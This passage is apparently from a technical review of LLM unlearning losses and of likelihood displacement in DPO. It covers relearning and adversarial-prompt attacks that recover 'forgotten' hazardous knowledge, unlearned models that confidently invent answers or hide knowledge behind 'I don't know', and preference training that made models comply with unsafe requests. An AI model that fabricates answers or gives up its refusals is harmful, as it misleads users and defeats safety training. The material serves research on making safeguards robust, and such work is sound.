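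Restricting NPO to the unwanted words helped only a little, and utility still fell by 74%. The loss on the general words rose even though training no longer penalized them, as one would expect when all tokens share the same parameters. Adding an ordinary prediction loss on the general words kept their loss low and slowed the decline in utility, but did not stop it.

The researchers attributed the remaining damage to softmax, because training can also lower a token's probability by raising the logits of other tokens, which distorts the rest of the distribution. They therefore replaced the probability ratio with a difference between logits:

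L = −(2/β) · log σ(β · d)

Here d is the average amount by which the unwanted tokens' logits have fallen below those of the reference model. This loss has the same lower bound as NPO, and because it uses an average, it doesn't depend on length in the same way. In principle, though, lowering every logit by the same amount would reduce the loss without changing any probabilities.

The full method, Targeted Preference Optimization, combines this loss with the prediction loss on general words. On Llama-2-7B, it reached a forget quality above 0.90 on all three TOFU tasks. It kept more than 85% of utility on the 1% and 5% tasks, and 70% on the 10% task.

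The method did less well on MUSE. Without a retain loss, its retained-knowledge score was zero on both the books and the news, as was NPO's. With a retain loss, it scored 40.2 on the books, far above NPO's 10.6 but below SimNPO's 52.7 in the same comparison. On the news it scored 43.7, but the model also retained most of what it should have forgotten, as its score on that material fell only from 63.7 to 54.7. Token selection thus works best where a few words contain the unwanted information. A set of harmful instructions may consist mostly of ordinary words that are dangerous in combination.

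### Adding safe text or limiting the adapter

Other researchers have kept gradient ascent but combined it with training on other texts. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) pairs each forgotten text with several similar but harmless ones and uses a smoothing rate to divide the training signal between them. The rates that worked best were negative, which under the paper's formula strengthens ascent on the forgotten text and adds ordinary training on the harmless texts. With four harmless texts and a rate of −4, for example, the forgotten text gets a coefficient of 4.2 for ascent and each harmless text gets 0.8 for ordinary training.

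This changes the direction of the update but doesn't bound anything, since the coefficient on the ascent term never shrinks. The researchers tested it on TOFU's 1% task, where runs are short. On OPT-2.7B, an older Meta model, forget quality rose from 0.054 with plain ascent to 0.405, while utility fell from 0.485 to 0.475. On Phi-1.5B, forget quality rose only to 0.097, the smallest improvement the test can detect with 40 questions, and on Llama-2-7B it did not improve.

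Garg and colleagues also left the ascent loss unchanged, but they applied a sine function to the LoRA adapter, which keeps every entry of its weight matrix between −1 and 1. They limited only the feed-forward layers, where weights and gradients grew much faster than in the attention layers. Applying the function to the original weights would have overwritten what the model learned in pretraining.

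On Phi-1.5B, the paper lists a forget quality of 0.94 for the bounded adapter and 0.00003 for NPO. That comparison overstates the advantage of bounding weights, because the NPO run changed all the model's parameters and the adapter run changed only 1.6%. An ordinary LoRA adapter with no limit on its weights, trained to maximize entropy with a retain loss, reached 0.79 and matched the bounded adapter's utility.

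Bounding the loss does not guarantee forgetting either. In the same comparison, the inverted hinge loss, another bounded replacement for ascent, preserved a utility of 0.51. But its forget quality was about 10⁻¹⁷, no better than before unlearning.

### Limiting the model's confidence

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It is zero if one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log V, if all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. Because of this maximum, training that maximizes entropy on the text to be forgotten has a definite end point.

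Toufikuzzaman and colleagues stop well before that point. For a text of N tokens, the forgetting loss in their method, BLADE, is

L = (1/N) · Σₜ max(0, τ log V − H(pₜ))

where H(pₜ) is the entropy at position t and τ is a target between 0 and 1. Once the entropy at a position reaches the target, the gradient there is exactly zero. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and τ = 0.5, for example, this happens when the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among about 360 tokens. NPO's weight only approaches zero, and it depends on the whole response, whereas this loss stops separately at each position and needs no reference model.

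Entesari and colleagues penalize the gap between the largest logit and the average logit. Their loss is the square of this gap, averaged over the positions in the text. It reaches its minimum of zero when all logits are equal. They also prove that a gap of at most δ limits the probability of the likeliest token to

1 / (1 + (V − 1) · exp(−Vδ / (V − 1)))

For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a gap of 10 allows a top probability of about 0.15, and a gap of 5 only about 0.001.

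Entesari and colleagues call this loss bounded, while Toufikuzzaman and colleagues call it unbounded. It is bounded below, so training can't lower it forever, but it has no upper bound, and its gradient on a logit grows with that logit's distance from the average. If the top logit is 15 above the average, the gradient on it is about 30, compared with at most 1 under gradient ascent. The gradient shrinks as the distribution flattens, but it can be very large at the start.

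Both methods also replace the fixed coefficient on the retain loss with a constraint. The developer sets a limit on the retain loss, and the coefficient rises whenever the loss exceeds that limit. In BLADE, the coefficient then falls only slowly, and each forgetting step comes after several ordinary training steps on retained data.

On TOFU's 10% task with the 1B Llama model, BLADE kept a utility of 0.593, almost identical to the retrained model's 0.591. In experiments by Entesari and colleagues, the logit method reached 0.602 on the 1B model and 0.725 on the 8B model, where the retrained model had 0.649.

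Neither method produces a model that closely matches a retrained one on the forgotten questions. After BLADE, the overlap between the model's answers and the original ones was 0.04, compared with 0.38 after retraining. Entesari and colleagues had another language model grade fluency, and the 1B model scored 8.0 out of 10 after their method and 9.7 after retraining. They explain that the model no longer makes coherent predictions on the forget set. A developer who used such a loss on dangerous requests would need to train the model further to turn its incoherent answers into refusals.

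The two methods differed more under harder conditions. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues enlarged the MUSE news forget set fourfold and, in a separate test, made four unlearning requests in sequence. The logit method collapsed on the larger set and, in the sequential test, after the second request. BLADE's composite score, which combines forgetting and retention, stayed between 0.52 and 0.55 throughout.

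Their experiments on the MUSE books, each with a single random seed, help to separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the protections around it:

| Version of BLADE | Retained knowledge (higher is better) | Word-for-word recall of the books (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 65.8 | 0.0 |
| Entropy target raised to the maximum | 60.4 | 0.3 |
| Gradient ascent as the forgetting loss | 6.0 | 0.3 |
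| Logit flattening as the forgetting loss | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO as the forgetting loss | 66.2 | 99.7 |
| All model weights trained, no adapter | 30.6 | 0.0 |
| No constraint on the retain loss | 9.2 | 0.2 |

With gradient ascent, the model collapsed despite every other protection. NPO preserved the model's knowledge but removed none of the text. The length effect is a plausible cause, since a small change to each token in a long passage is enough to make NPO's weight vanish. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

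Stopping each token at an entropy target, instead of pushing it to a uniform distribution, raised retained knowledge by only about five points. The constraint on the retain loss mattered far more. Without it, the model lost most of the knowledge it was meant to retain, even though the forgetting loss was bounded, that loss had exactly zero gradient on forgotten tokens, and the model still trained on retained data before every forgetting step.

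## What a stable forgetting loss leaves in the model

A model can keep its abilities after unlearning and still contain what it was supposed to lose. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* distinguishes between suppression, in which the model stops producing unwanted material under ordinary prompts, weakened internal representations, and actual removal. It classes most gradient-based methods as suppression.

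*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) counts information as removed only if the final weights and the answer share no mutual information. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the final weights of a model that had unlearned the date should not be predictably different. Nobody can measure this directly in a large model, so researchers try to recover the information instead.

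### Relearning tests

A relearning test trains the unlearned model a little further and checks whether forgotten material returns. If researchers train and test on the same facts, they can't tell whether the model recovered them or learned them again. Deeb and Roger avoid this by using facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They make the model unlearn all the facts, retrain it on four fifths of them and test it on the rest. Any accuracy above chance must come from information that was still in the weights after unlearning.

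They applied the test to versions of Llama 3 8B unlearned with gradient difference, training on wrong answers, or RMU, which pushes the model's internal activations on unwanted text towards a random vector. Each method had reduced the model's retained accuracy by at most 5%. For facts from pretraining, the unlearned models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

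When the facts were invented birthdays that the model had learned in fine-tuning, the figure was below 35% for gradient difference and wrong answers but stayed high for RMU. Deeb and Roger conclude that benchmarks using such fine-tuned facts may overestimate robustness.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on the forget set of the TOFU benchmark. Models that had undergone gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" training quickly regained the forgotten answers, while a model retrained without the forget set resisted relearning best.

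A failed recovery attempt is weak evidence that unlearning worked. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), attempts at the lowest learning rate recovered almost nothing from any model, and attempts with one common optimizer recovered nothing. A developer who tried only those settings would wrongly conclude that unlearning had succeeded.

Recovering forgotten information doesn't always require training. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) reports a forget quality of 0.919 for NPO on TOFU's 1% task, yet one type of adversarial prompt succeeded 72.5% of the time. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, point out that a model can often work out a forgotten fact from related facts it has kept.

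*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers one explanation for the easy recovery. Unlearning mainly changes the few directions along which a model's internal representations vary most, and relearning restores those directions first.

### The margin cliff

Yin and colleagues look for the cause in how far each method pushes the forgotten answer. They define the margin of a correct token as

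m = log p(correct token) − log p(strongest competitor)

The margin is the log-probability of the correct token minus that of its most likely competitor. At zero, the two tokens are equally likely. Above zero, a model that always picks the most likely token still gives the correct one. At −2, the correct token is about seven times less likely than its competitor. The margin is measured at the most uncertain position in each answer and averaged over the forget set.

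Researchers tested 14 unlearning methods, excluding plain gradient ascent, on Llama 3 models of three sizes. In 41 of the 42 combinations, the margin between the correct token and its competitor stayed above that of a model retrained without the forgotten authors, a pattern they call the margin cliff. The exception was the 8B model that had collapsed under gradient difference. On the 1B model, margins ranged from −0.14 to −2.33, compared with −4.01 after retraining. The competitor was therefore at most about ten times as likely as the correct token, against 55 times in the retrained model. In eight of the 42 combinations, the average margin was still positive.

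Part of the proposed explanation is that many forgetting losses are token-saturating, meaning that the gradient on the correct token's logit is bounded by a function ρ(p) of the token's probability p, which approaches zero as p does. NPO is one example, with ρ(p) proportional to p^β. Forgotten and retained answers share many words, so the retain loss tends to raise the probability of the forgotten tokens. As the forgetting gradient shrinks, the two losses eventually balance, and training settles with the answer only slightly past the decision boundary.

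However, four of the 14 methods have a push that does not fade in this way, and they stopped in the same range. On the 1B model, gradient difference reached −2.33 and NPO −2.03. A fading push therefore can't be the whole explanation. For these four methods, the paper assumes that the retain loss keeps the correct token's odds above some floor. Its theorem then follows because, if the correct token has probability p, its strongest competitor has probability at most 1 − p, so the margin is at least log(p / (1 − p)). Measured odds confirm the cliff this way in 34 combinations, but they show only that the margins are high and don't explain why.

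### Margin calibration

The remedy in the same paper, margin calibration, gives an already unlearned model 80 more training steps. The added loss, averaged over tokens, is

(1/κ) · log(1 + exp(κ(m − m*)))

where m* is the retrained model's margin for that token and κ is 5. The push on the margin is σ(κ(m − m*)). This is 0.99 when the margin is 1 above the target, 0.5 at the target and 0.01 when it is 1 below. It depends on the distance still to go, so it stays strong even if the token is already unlikely. The original method's loss keeps running, and a KL term limits changes on unrelated instructions.

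To test the result, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 20 forgotten question-answer pairs, then measured how much its answers to other forgotten questions overlapped with the correct answers. The table gives results for the 1B model on TOFU's 10% task. UNDIAL trains a model towards its own original predictions, but with the correct token made less likely.

| Method | Does the push fade as the token becomes unlikely? | Margin before calibration | Overlap after relearning, uncalibrated | Overlap after relearning, calibrated |
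|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | No | −2.33 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| RMU | No | −1.22 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| NPO | Yes | −2.03 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| SimNPO | Yes | −0.59 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| UNDIAL | No, it stops at a target | −0.14 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Mean of all 14 | | −1.26 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Calibration lowered the overlap in all 97 combinations of method, model and dataset that the paper tested. With the original model as the anchor, which a developer without a retrained model would have to use, the mean overlap rose only to 0.20. Average utility fell sharply, from 0.27 to 0.11.

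The overlap scores are an imperfect measure of what a model remembers. In Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' comparison, a retrained 1B model scored 0.38 on forgotten questions without having seen the answers, presumably because TOFU's answers follow predictable templates. NPO's 0.35 after relearning may therefore reflect recovered fluency more than recovered facts. A calibrated score of 0.03 is far below what ignorance alone would produce, so it partly measures broken output. The 20 training questions can also concern the same authors as the test questions, a leak that Deeb and Roger's design prevents.

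Some facts did come back, though. In a published example, a gradient-difference model gave a wrong name for an author before relearning and the correct full name afterwards. The calibrated version went from producing strings of punctuation to writing a fluent sentence that left the name out.

Calibration also overshoots its target. On the 1B model, the calibrated margins averaged about 31 below the retrained model's, which made the odds of the correct token against its competitor more than 20 trillion times lower. Statistical tests for whether a text was in the training data worked almost as well after calibration as before, because the model's confidence on forgotten text had gone from unusually high to unusually low. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) likewise finds that gradient ascent and NPO make forgotten text too unlikely. On TOFU their predictions diverged from a retrained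 model's by 0.7 to 1.2, compared with about 0.1 for methods designed to restore earlier behaviour.

### Whether the model admits ignorance

Even an ideal unlearned model might behave badly by a safety developer's standards. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* argues that unlearning should aim for the predictions of a model trained without the data, not refusal. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue that a model should admit what it no longer knows, and they count confident invention as dishonest. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of heart risks, a model unlearned with RMU invented a description. Gu and colleagues' standard seems better for dangerous subjects, because a made-up medical answer can itself cause harm.

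The researchers tested nine methods for unlearning hazardous biology, mainly on the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr. Accuracy on four-option questions, where chance is 25%, indicates whether the knowledge is gone. They also asked each model roughly 1,200 questions without options and counted how often it declined to answer. When it declined, they asked whether it was really sure it didn't know, and checked whether it still refused. They used general-knowledge questions to check whether the model refused indiscriminately or had lost other knowledge.

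A further test adds "I don't know" as a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions, then replaces it with an irrelevant sentence about the weather. If a model picks the weather sentence as often as it picked "I don't know", then picking "I don't know" wasn't an expression of ignorance.

Training models to reply "I don't know" mostly hid their knowledge. On a second model, with 8 billion parameters, this training lowered multiple-choice accuracy only from 71.1% to 70.7%. NPO brought that model's accuracy close to chance, and the model chose "I don't know" 71% of the time. But it chose a sentence about the weather just as often when that was offered instead. On Zephyr, shuffling the options reduced the NPO-trained model's rate of choosing either one to just under the 20% expected from guessing.

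NPO also badly damaged Zephyr. The model answered 53 general-knowledge questions correctly instead of 1,591 and stopped following instructions, yet it still scored 43.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, down from 58.5%. A model's written answers can evidently break down without a matching fall in its multiple-choice scores. This weakens one defence of margin calibration, that MMLU scores mostly held up on the 3B and 8B models.

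Gu and colleagues attribute the damage to unbounded losses, which push the model into extreme confidence in a few irrelevant tokens. The measured confidence fits that description, but the explanation holds only for gradient ascent, because the NPO loss is bounded. The researchers took their NPO model from a public repository, so its training settings may have contributed to the damage.

The proposed remedy, ReVa, starts from a model already unlearned with RMU or a similar method. It gives this model 20 unanswerable questions and averages the model's internal activations just before it replies. It then trains the model to move its activations on hazardous text towards this average, with a retain loss to protect other abilities. The penalty is the squared distance to the average, so it reaches its minimum of zero when the activations match the average.

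| Training on Zephyr | Declined at first | Declined and stood by it |
|---|---|---|
| RMU alone | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR (a variant of RMU), then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

With RMU and ReVa, accuracy on the hazardous questions was 30.6%, and general knowledge was unharmed. The refusal rate fell from 64% in the first round of conversation to 25% by the fifth. The follow-up test is also lenient, since a model that usually answers "yes" would pass it. When ReVa was used without RMU first, the model declined only 2.4% of the questions and kept its original accuracy. Gu and colleagues did not test any of these models against relearning, so the refusals may be as easy to undo as other forms of suppression.

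### Whether a longer push removes more

Yin and colleagues' experiments support a trade-off between shallow suppression and damage. Plain gradient ascent left an overlap of only 0.04 after relearning, but in that single run the model lost all its utility. Removing gradient difference's own ascent term during calibration was a more informative test. Overlap after relearning rose from 0.16 to 0.30, which is direct evidence that continued ascent was making recovery harder.

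The comparison across methods is only suggestive. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.91 between margin and recovery on the 1B model, but this pools calibrated and uncalibrated models, which differ greatly on both measures. The correlation calculated from the published figures for the 14 uncalibrated models alone is about 0.6, and those methods differ in many ways other than their margins.

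The trade-off also depends on the weight of the KL term. Quadrupling that weight improved the calibrated gradient-difference model on both counts, raising utility from 0.11 to 0.22 and lowering overlap from 0.16 to 0.05. But it made SimNPO much easier to reverse, with overlap rising from 0.03 to 0.19.

Damaging a model's other knowledge does not guarantee that unlearning has removed the target knowledge. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained questions dropped to 25%, and retraining still restored much of the forgotten knowledge. Retraining often recovered it even after unlearning without any retain loss.

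Another experiment separates the push against an output from the loss of the internal representations behind it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar, then continued training on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the other rules in their output, but they could still interpret those rules in a prompt until they had received orders of magnitude more training.

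The optimizer, Adam, changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate η at every step. Over t steps, a parameter moves about ηt if the steps all point the same way, but only about η√t if their directions are random. Covering a distance d therefore takes about d/η steps in the first case and (d/η)² in the second. A learning rate ten times smaller should make directed change ten times slower and random drift a hundred times slower. In experiments at three learning rates, suppression scaled like directed change and the loss of representations scaled like random drift.

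Luo and colleagues then dropped each unwanted token from the loss once its logit was a fixed margin below the largest. Suppression levelled off, as intended, but the representations decayed as fast as before. In these models, random drift eroded the underlying knowledge, and continuing to push the unwanted tokens' logits down did not add to the erosion.

A similar pattern appeared in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100. If French text returned to the training data before about step 100, the model recovered the language immediately. If the text returned later, the model relearned French much less easily.

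None of this training used negative examples, and the main models were small, so the result may not carry over to unlearning. But it does cast doubt on the idea that a longer push is what removes knowledge. Random drift is also a poor way to unlearn, since it could wear away any ability the training data doesn't exercise. Luo and colleagues found that a penalty for moving away from the original parameters delayed the loss of the unused rules and could prevent it entirely. Keeping a model close to its starting point may therefore protect unwanted knowledge along with useful abilities.

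## Preference training that made models refuse less

An unlearning loss specifies only what a model should stop producing. Preference training also supplies a better response to each prompt to receive the lost probability, but that response often becomes less likely too. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that this effect, called likelihood displacement, can undo safety training.

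Displacement is measured by the average log probability of the preferred responses in the training data. It is benign if the lost probability goes to responses of similar quality, such as a rewording of the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse responses.

### Training on pairs of refusals

The main experiment was meant to make two chat models, Google's Gemma-2B-IT and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse dangerous requests more often. Both already refused most of them. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. In the original results, *SORRY-Bench* (2024) lists Gemma-2B-IT as complying with about 19% of them.

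For each prompt, the researchers sampled two responses from the model being trained, and a judge model labelled each one as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals. If both responses had the same label, a reward model chose between them. The researchers then trained each model with DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
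|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the test prompts showed similar drops. Safety training often gives up some safety for helpfulness, but that doesn't explain the drops here because the only aim was refusal. The reward model's choices don't explain them either, since breaking ties at random had much the same effect.

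The preference pairs caused the problem. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO penalized one refusal to favour another. After training, the models complied with some requests that they had refused both times when the researchers sampled responses for the training data.

### What DPO's update weight depends on

DPO's update weight does not protect the preferred response, because it depends only on the gap between the two responses. To derive it, write u for the scaled gap between the two log ratios:

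u = β log ρ⁺ − β log ρ⁻

The loss is −log σ(u), and its derivative with respect to u is −σ(−u). The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of u is β times the difference between the gradients of the two log probabilities. A training step is therefore

Δθ = η · β σ(−u) · [∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)]

The update weight, β σ(−u), is the same for both responses. Written in terms of the ratios, it is

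w = β · (ρ⁻)^β / [(ρ⁺)^β + (ρ⁻)^β]

The table shows this weight as a fraction of β.

| Rejected response's ratio | Preferred ratio stays at 1, β = 0.1 | Preferred ratio stays at 1, β = 1 | Preferred ratio falls equally, any β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.0001 | 0.28 | 0.0001 | 0.50 |

If the preferred response keeps its original probability, the weight fades as NPO's does. But if both responses become less likely by the same factor, the weight stays at half of β, and training keeps pushing the rejected response down however unlikely it becomes. The loss also stays at its starting value of log 2 (about 0.69), even when both responses are 10,000 times less likely than before.

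If the preferred response becomes 100 times less likely and the rejected one 10,000 times less likely, the loss with β = 0.1 still improves, from 0.69 to 0.49.

Two refusals of the same request often share most of their wording, so it is hard for training to separate their probabilities. The weight on such a pair probably stays near one half for a long time.

### How preferring "No" to "Never" raised "Yes"

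Razin and colleagues reproduced the problem with single-token answers. For each prompt, the model had to say whether it agreed with a statement. After one epoch of ordinary training on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table shows the largest drop during training, averaged over the ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Preferred token's probability | Opposing tokens that gained |
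|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | No, Never, Maybe |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None notable |

In the last case, the displacement was harmless because the probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". When the preferred and rejected tokens were close in meaning, the tokens that gained probability often meant the opposite of both.

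Other researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, interference between training examples or the initial round of ordinary training. This experiment shows that none of these is necessary. Displacement occurred even in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a single prompt. Results were similar for models that skipped the initial training and for models trained with IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses instead of an ever larger one.

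The explanation lies in how a model computes its logits. Before predicting a token, the network summarizes the text so far in a vector h, called the hidden embedding. Each token t in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, its unembedding Wₜ, and its logit is the inner product Wₜ · h. Training on the pair then works as follows:

1. DPO widens the gap between the log probabilities of "No" and "Never". The softmax denominators cancel, so this gap is (W_No − W_Never) · h.
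2. The gradient of the gap with respect to h is W_No − W_Never, so training moves h in that direction.
3. Every token's logit depends on h. The logit of token t therefore changes in proportion to Wₜ · (W_No − W_Never), whether or not t was in the training pair.

A small invented example makes this concrete. Give each token a two-dimensional unembedding, in which the first number stands for agreement. "Never" is a more emphatic form of "No", so it lies further in the same direction. The difference W_No − W_Never is then (1, −1). Start with h at (−1, −4) and take one step of size 1:

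| Token | Unembedding | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (−1, 0) | 0.84 | −1 | 0.50 |
| Never (rejected) | (−2, 1) | 0.04 | −3 | 0.003 |
| Yes | (1, 0) | 0.11 | +1 | 0.50 |

This step makes "No" about 150 times as likely as "Never", up from 20 times, which is an improvement by DPO's measure. But moving the model away from "Never" also moves it away from disagreement, so "No" becomes less likely too, and most of the probability it loses goes to "Yes".

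In general, if the unembeddings stay fixed, the log probability of the preferred token changes at a rate proportional to

(W⁺ − W̄) · (W⁺ − W⁻)

where W̄ is the average unembedding of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. At the start of the example this is −0.14, so "No" loses probability from the outset. Multiplying out the product gives the two causes that Razin and colleagues name in their theorem. The first is a large inner product between the preferred and rejected unembeddings. The second is the presence of other likely tokens whose unembeddings point in the direction W⁺ − W⁻.

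The full theorem also allows training to change the unembeddings. This adds a term that always raises the preferred token's probability, so displacement occurs only if the other terms outweigh it. The theorem treats h as a freely adjustable parameter and describes the direction of change at one instant, not the result of a whole run.

The earlier softmax calculation gave a refusal and a harmful answer separate logits, which corresponds to unembeddings of equal length at right angles to each other. With that geometry the preferred option always gains probability, so the calculation could not show displacement.

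### The CHES score

For longer responses, hidden embeddings matter as well as unembeddings. When a negative update lowers a token's logit at a position with hidden embedding h⁻, it changes the unembeddings. This also changes the logits at any other position, in proportion to the inner product of h⁻ and the hidden embedding there. A penalty on the rejected response therefore carries over to the preferred one if their hidden embeddings are similar, although the positive update on the preferred response works against this.

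The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score compares these two effects. Let S⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions in the preferred response, and S⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − S⁺ · S⁺

A higher score means a more similar pair and predicts more displacement. In the underlying theorem, each inner product between two positions has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions at those positions. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive, so they set them all to 1.

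To test the score, they used it to rank the pairs in two general preference datasets, took groups of 512 from the bottom, the top and three points between, and trained a model on each group. On UltraFeedback, the higher a group's score, the more the preferred responses lost probability, while training on low-scoring groups made them more likely. Two simpler measures did not predict displacement: the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings.

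The score partly measures length. Almost all inner products between hidden embeddings in Llama-3-8B are positive, so a long rejected response raises the score even if its content is quite different. The length-normalized version avoids this by replacing the sums with averages, M⁺ and M⁻:

normalized CHES = M⁺ · M⁻ − M⁺ · M⁺

### Filtering pairs, adding a supervised term and using distinct pairs

Razin and colleagues tried three remedies in the refusal experiment. The first kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. This prevented the drop in refusals and raised the refusal rate more than the second remedy, which added an ordinary prediction loss on the preferred response. The gradient of that loss doesn't depend on the gap between the responses, so it keeps raising the preferred response's probability when DPO alone would let it fall.

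The third remedy replaced the sampled pairs with "gold" responses from SORRY-Bench, written by various other models and labelled by human raters. With these pairs, whose two responses were clearly distinct, the preferred responses became more likely and refusal rates did not collapse.

Filtering worked but discarded most of the pairs. SORRY-Bench has only about 440 prompts, so the filtered set held roughly 20 pairs. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more brought back the drop in refusals. The researchers also did not try to keep the models helpful, so some of the gain may have come from the models refusing more requests of all kinds.

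In most of the high-scoring pairs, both responses had the same label. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of non-refusals. The second result is less surprising, because those pairs reward a non-refusal to an unsafe request. A developer who already has refusal labels could get much of the benefit by dropping both kinds of pair, without computing any embeddings.

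### The squeezing effect in preference training

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, had instead attributed displacement to the squeezing effect, which moves probability to whichever output was already most likely.

One study trained small Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probabilities of many other responses during training. These included rewordings of both responses in a pair, answers to other questions and random sentences. Under DPO, rewordings of preferred responses lost probability more slowly than rewordings of rejected ones, as hoped, but every kind of response tracked became less likely.

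To find where the missing probability went, Ren and Sutherland fed the model the preferred response one token at a time and recorded the probability of the model's top choice at each position. The summed log probability of these top choices rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, faster than that of the preferred responses rose during ordinary training (from −130 to −90). The top choices don't necessarily form a good answer, and they suggest that the rise explains why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

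Their remedy was to train the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO. This raises the rejected responses' starting probability, so penalizing them causes less squeezing. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat the baseline's in 69% of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude 3. Before DPO, both figures were 47%. Safety developers could hardly use this method, because they would first have to teach the model to give the harmful answers.

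Squeezing can't fully explain displacement. Ren and Sutherland derive the squeezing effect for single-token answers with fixed hidden embeddings. Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting DPO never makes the preferred response less likely, because the positive update offsets the squeezing. Displacement requires either hidden embeddings that change or responses long enough for the positive and negative updates to act in different contexts. Even so, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and displacement as the same phenomenon.

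The two accounts lead to different advice about data. If squeezing is the main cause, the rejected responses should be ones the model is likely to produce. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) supports this view for models that process both images and text, finding that squeezing occurs when the rejected answer is an "easy negative". If similarity is the main cause, the two responses in a pair should differ clearly, whoever wrote them.

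The refusal experiment favours the second view. Its harmful pairs came from the model itself, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend for DPO data. The gold pairs came from other models and caused no displacement. But this is only one experiment, and the researchers also labelled the two sets of pairs differently.

### Negative updates over a whole training run

Both accounts analyse what happens in a single step. To find out whether such effects last, Wang and colleagues made the checkpoint measurements mentioned earlier, with a method they call endpoint probing. They take the final model's answers to a set of held-out prompts and call these the endpoints. At each earlier checkpoint, they calculate

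δ = ∇L_end · ∇L_part

Here L_end is the prediction loss on the endpoints, and L_part is either the positive or the negative part of the training loss. A small step on that part alone would make the final answers more likely if δ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

This separates the two kinds of update, which measurements of a response's probability during training can't do. In tests, δ tracked the actual effect of one step almost perfectly. The researchers applied δ to four methods, including Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method.

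| Training method | Positive updates | Negative updates |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | None | Towards the endpoints throughout |
| DPO, prompts like the training data | Towards the endpoints | No clear effect |
| DPO, prompts from another dataset | Towards at first, away later | Away at first, towards later |
| PPO and GRPO | Towards the endpoints | Mostly away from the endpoints |

When training uses only negative updates, as in NPO, those updates steer the model towards its eventual answers. This fits the idea that penalizing some responses implicitly selects others. The idea fits less well for methods that also use positive updates. In PPO, the positive and negative updates nearly cancelled along the direction of the endpoints, although the updates themselves were far from zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that PPO's negative updates help the model keep exploring alternatives.

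An update that moves the model away from the endpoints can still help. The model won fewer comparisons when the researchers removed either the negative part of DPO early in training or the positive part late in training. They conclude that each part, at the stage when it opposes the endpoints, restrains the other.

They then built a version of DPO that gradually shifts weight from the positive part to the negative part:

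L = 2(1 − λ) · L⁺ + 2λ · L⁻

where λ rises from 0 to 1 over a chosen stretch of training. At λ = ½ this is ordinary DPO. The schedule improved win rates on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness.

Using the same schedule for refusals without further tests would be risky. As λ approaches 1, training stops pushing up the probability of the preferred refusal, and the problem in the refusal experiment was that this probability fell. Endpoint probing also uses the final model's answers as its reference, even if they are bad, so an update that pushed a model towards compliance would score well if the model ended up complying.

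### Displacement in newer models

Displacement still occurs in newer models, but it doesn't always reduce refusals. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, studied eight model families, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and OLMo 3. They started with models that had no safety training, trained them to follow instructions, and then ran DPO on a public dataset of safety preferences.

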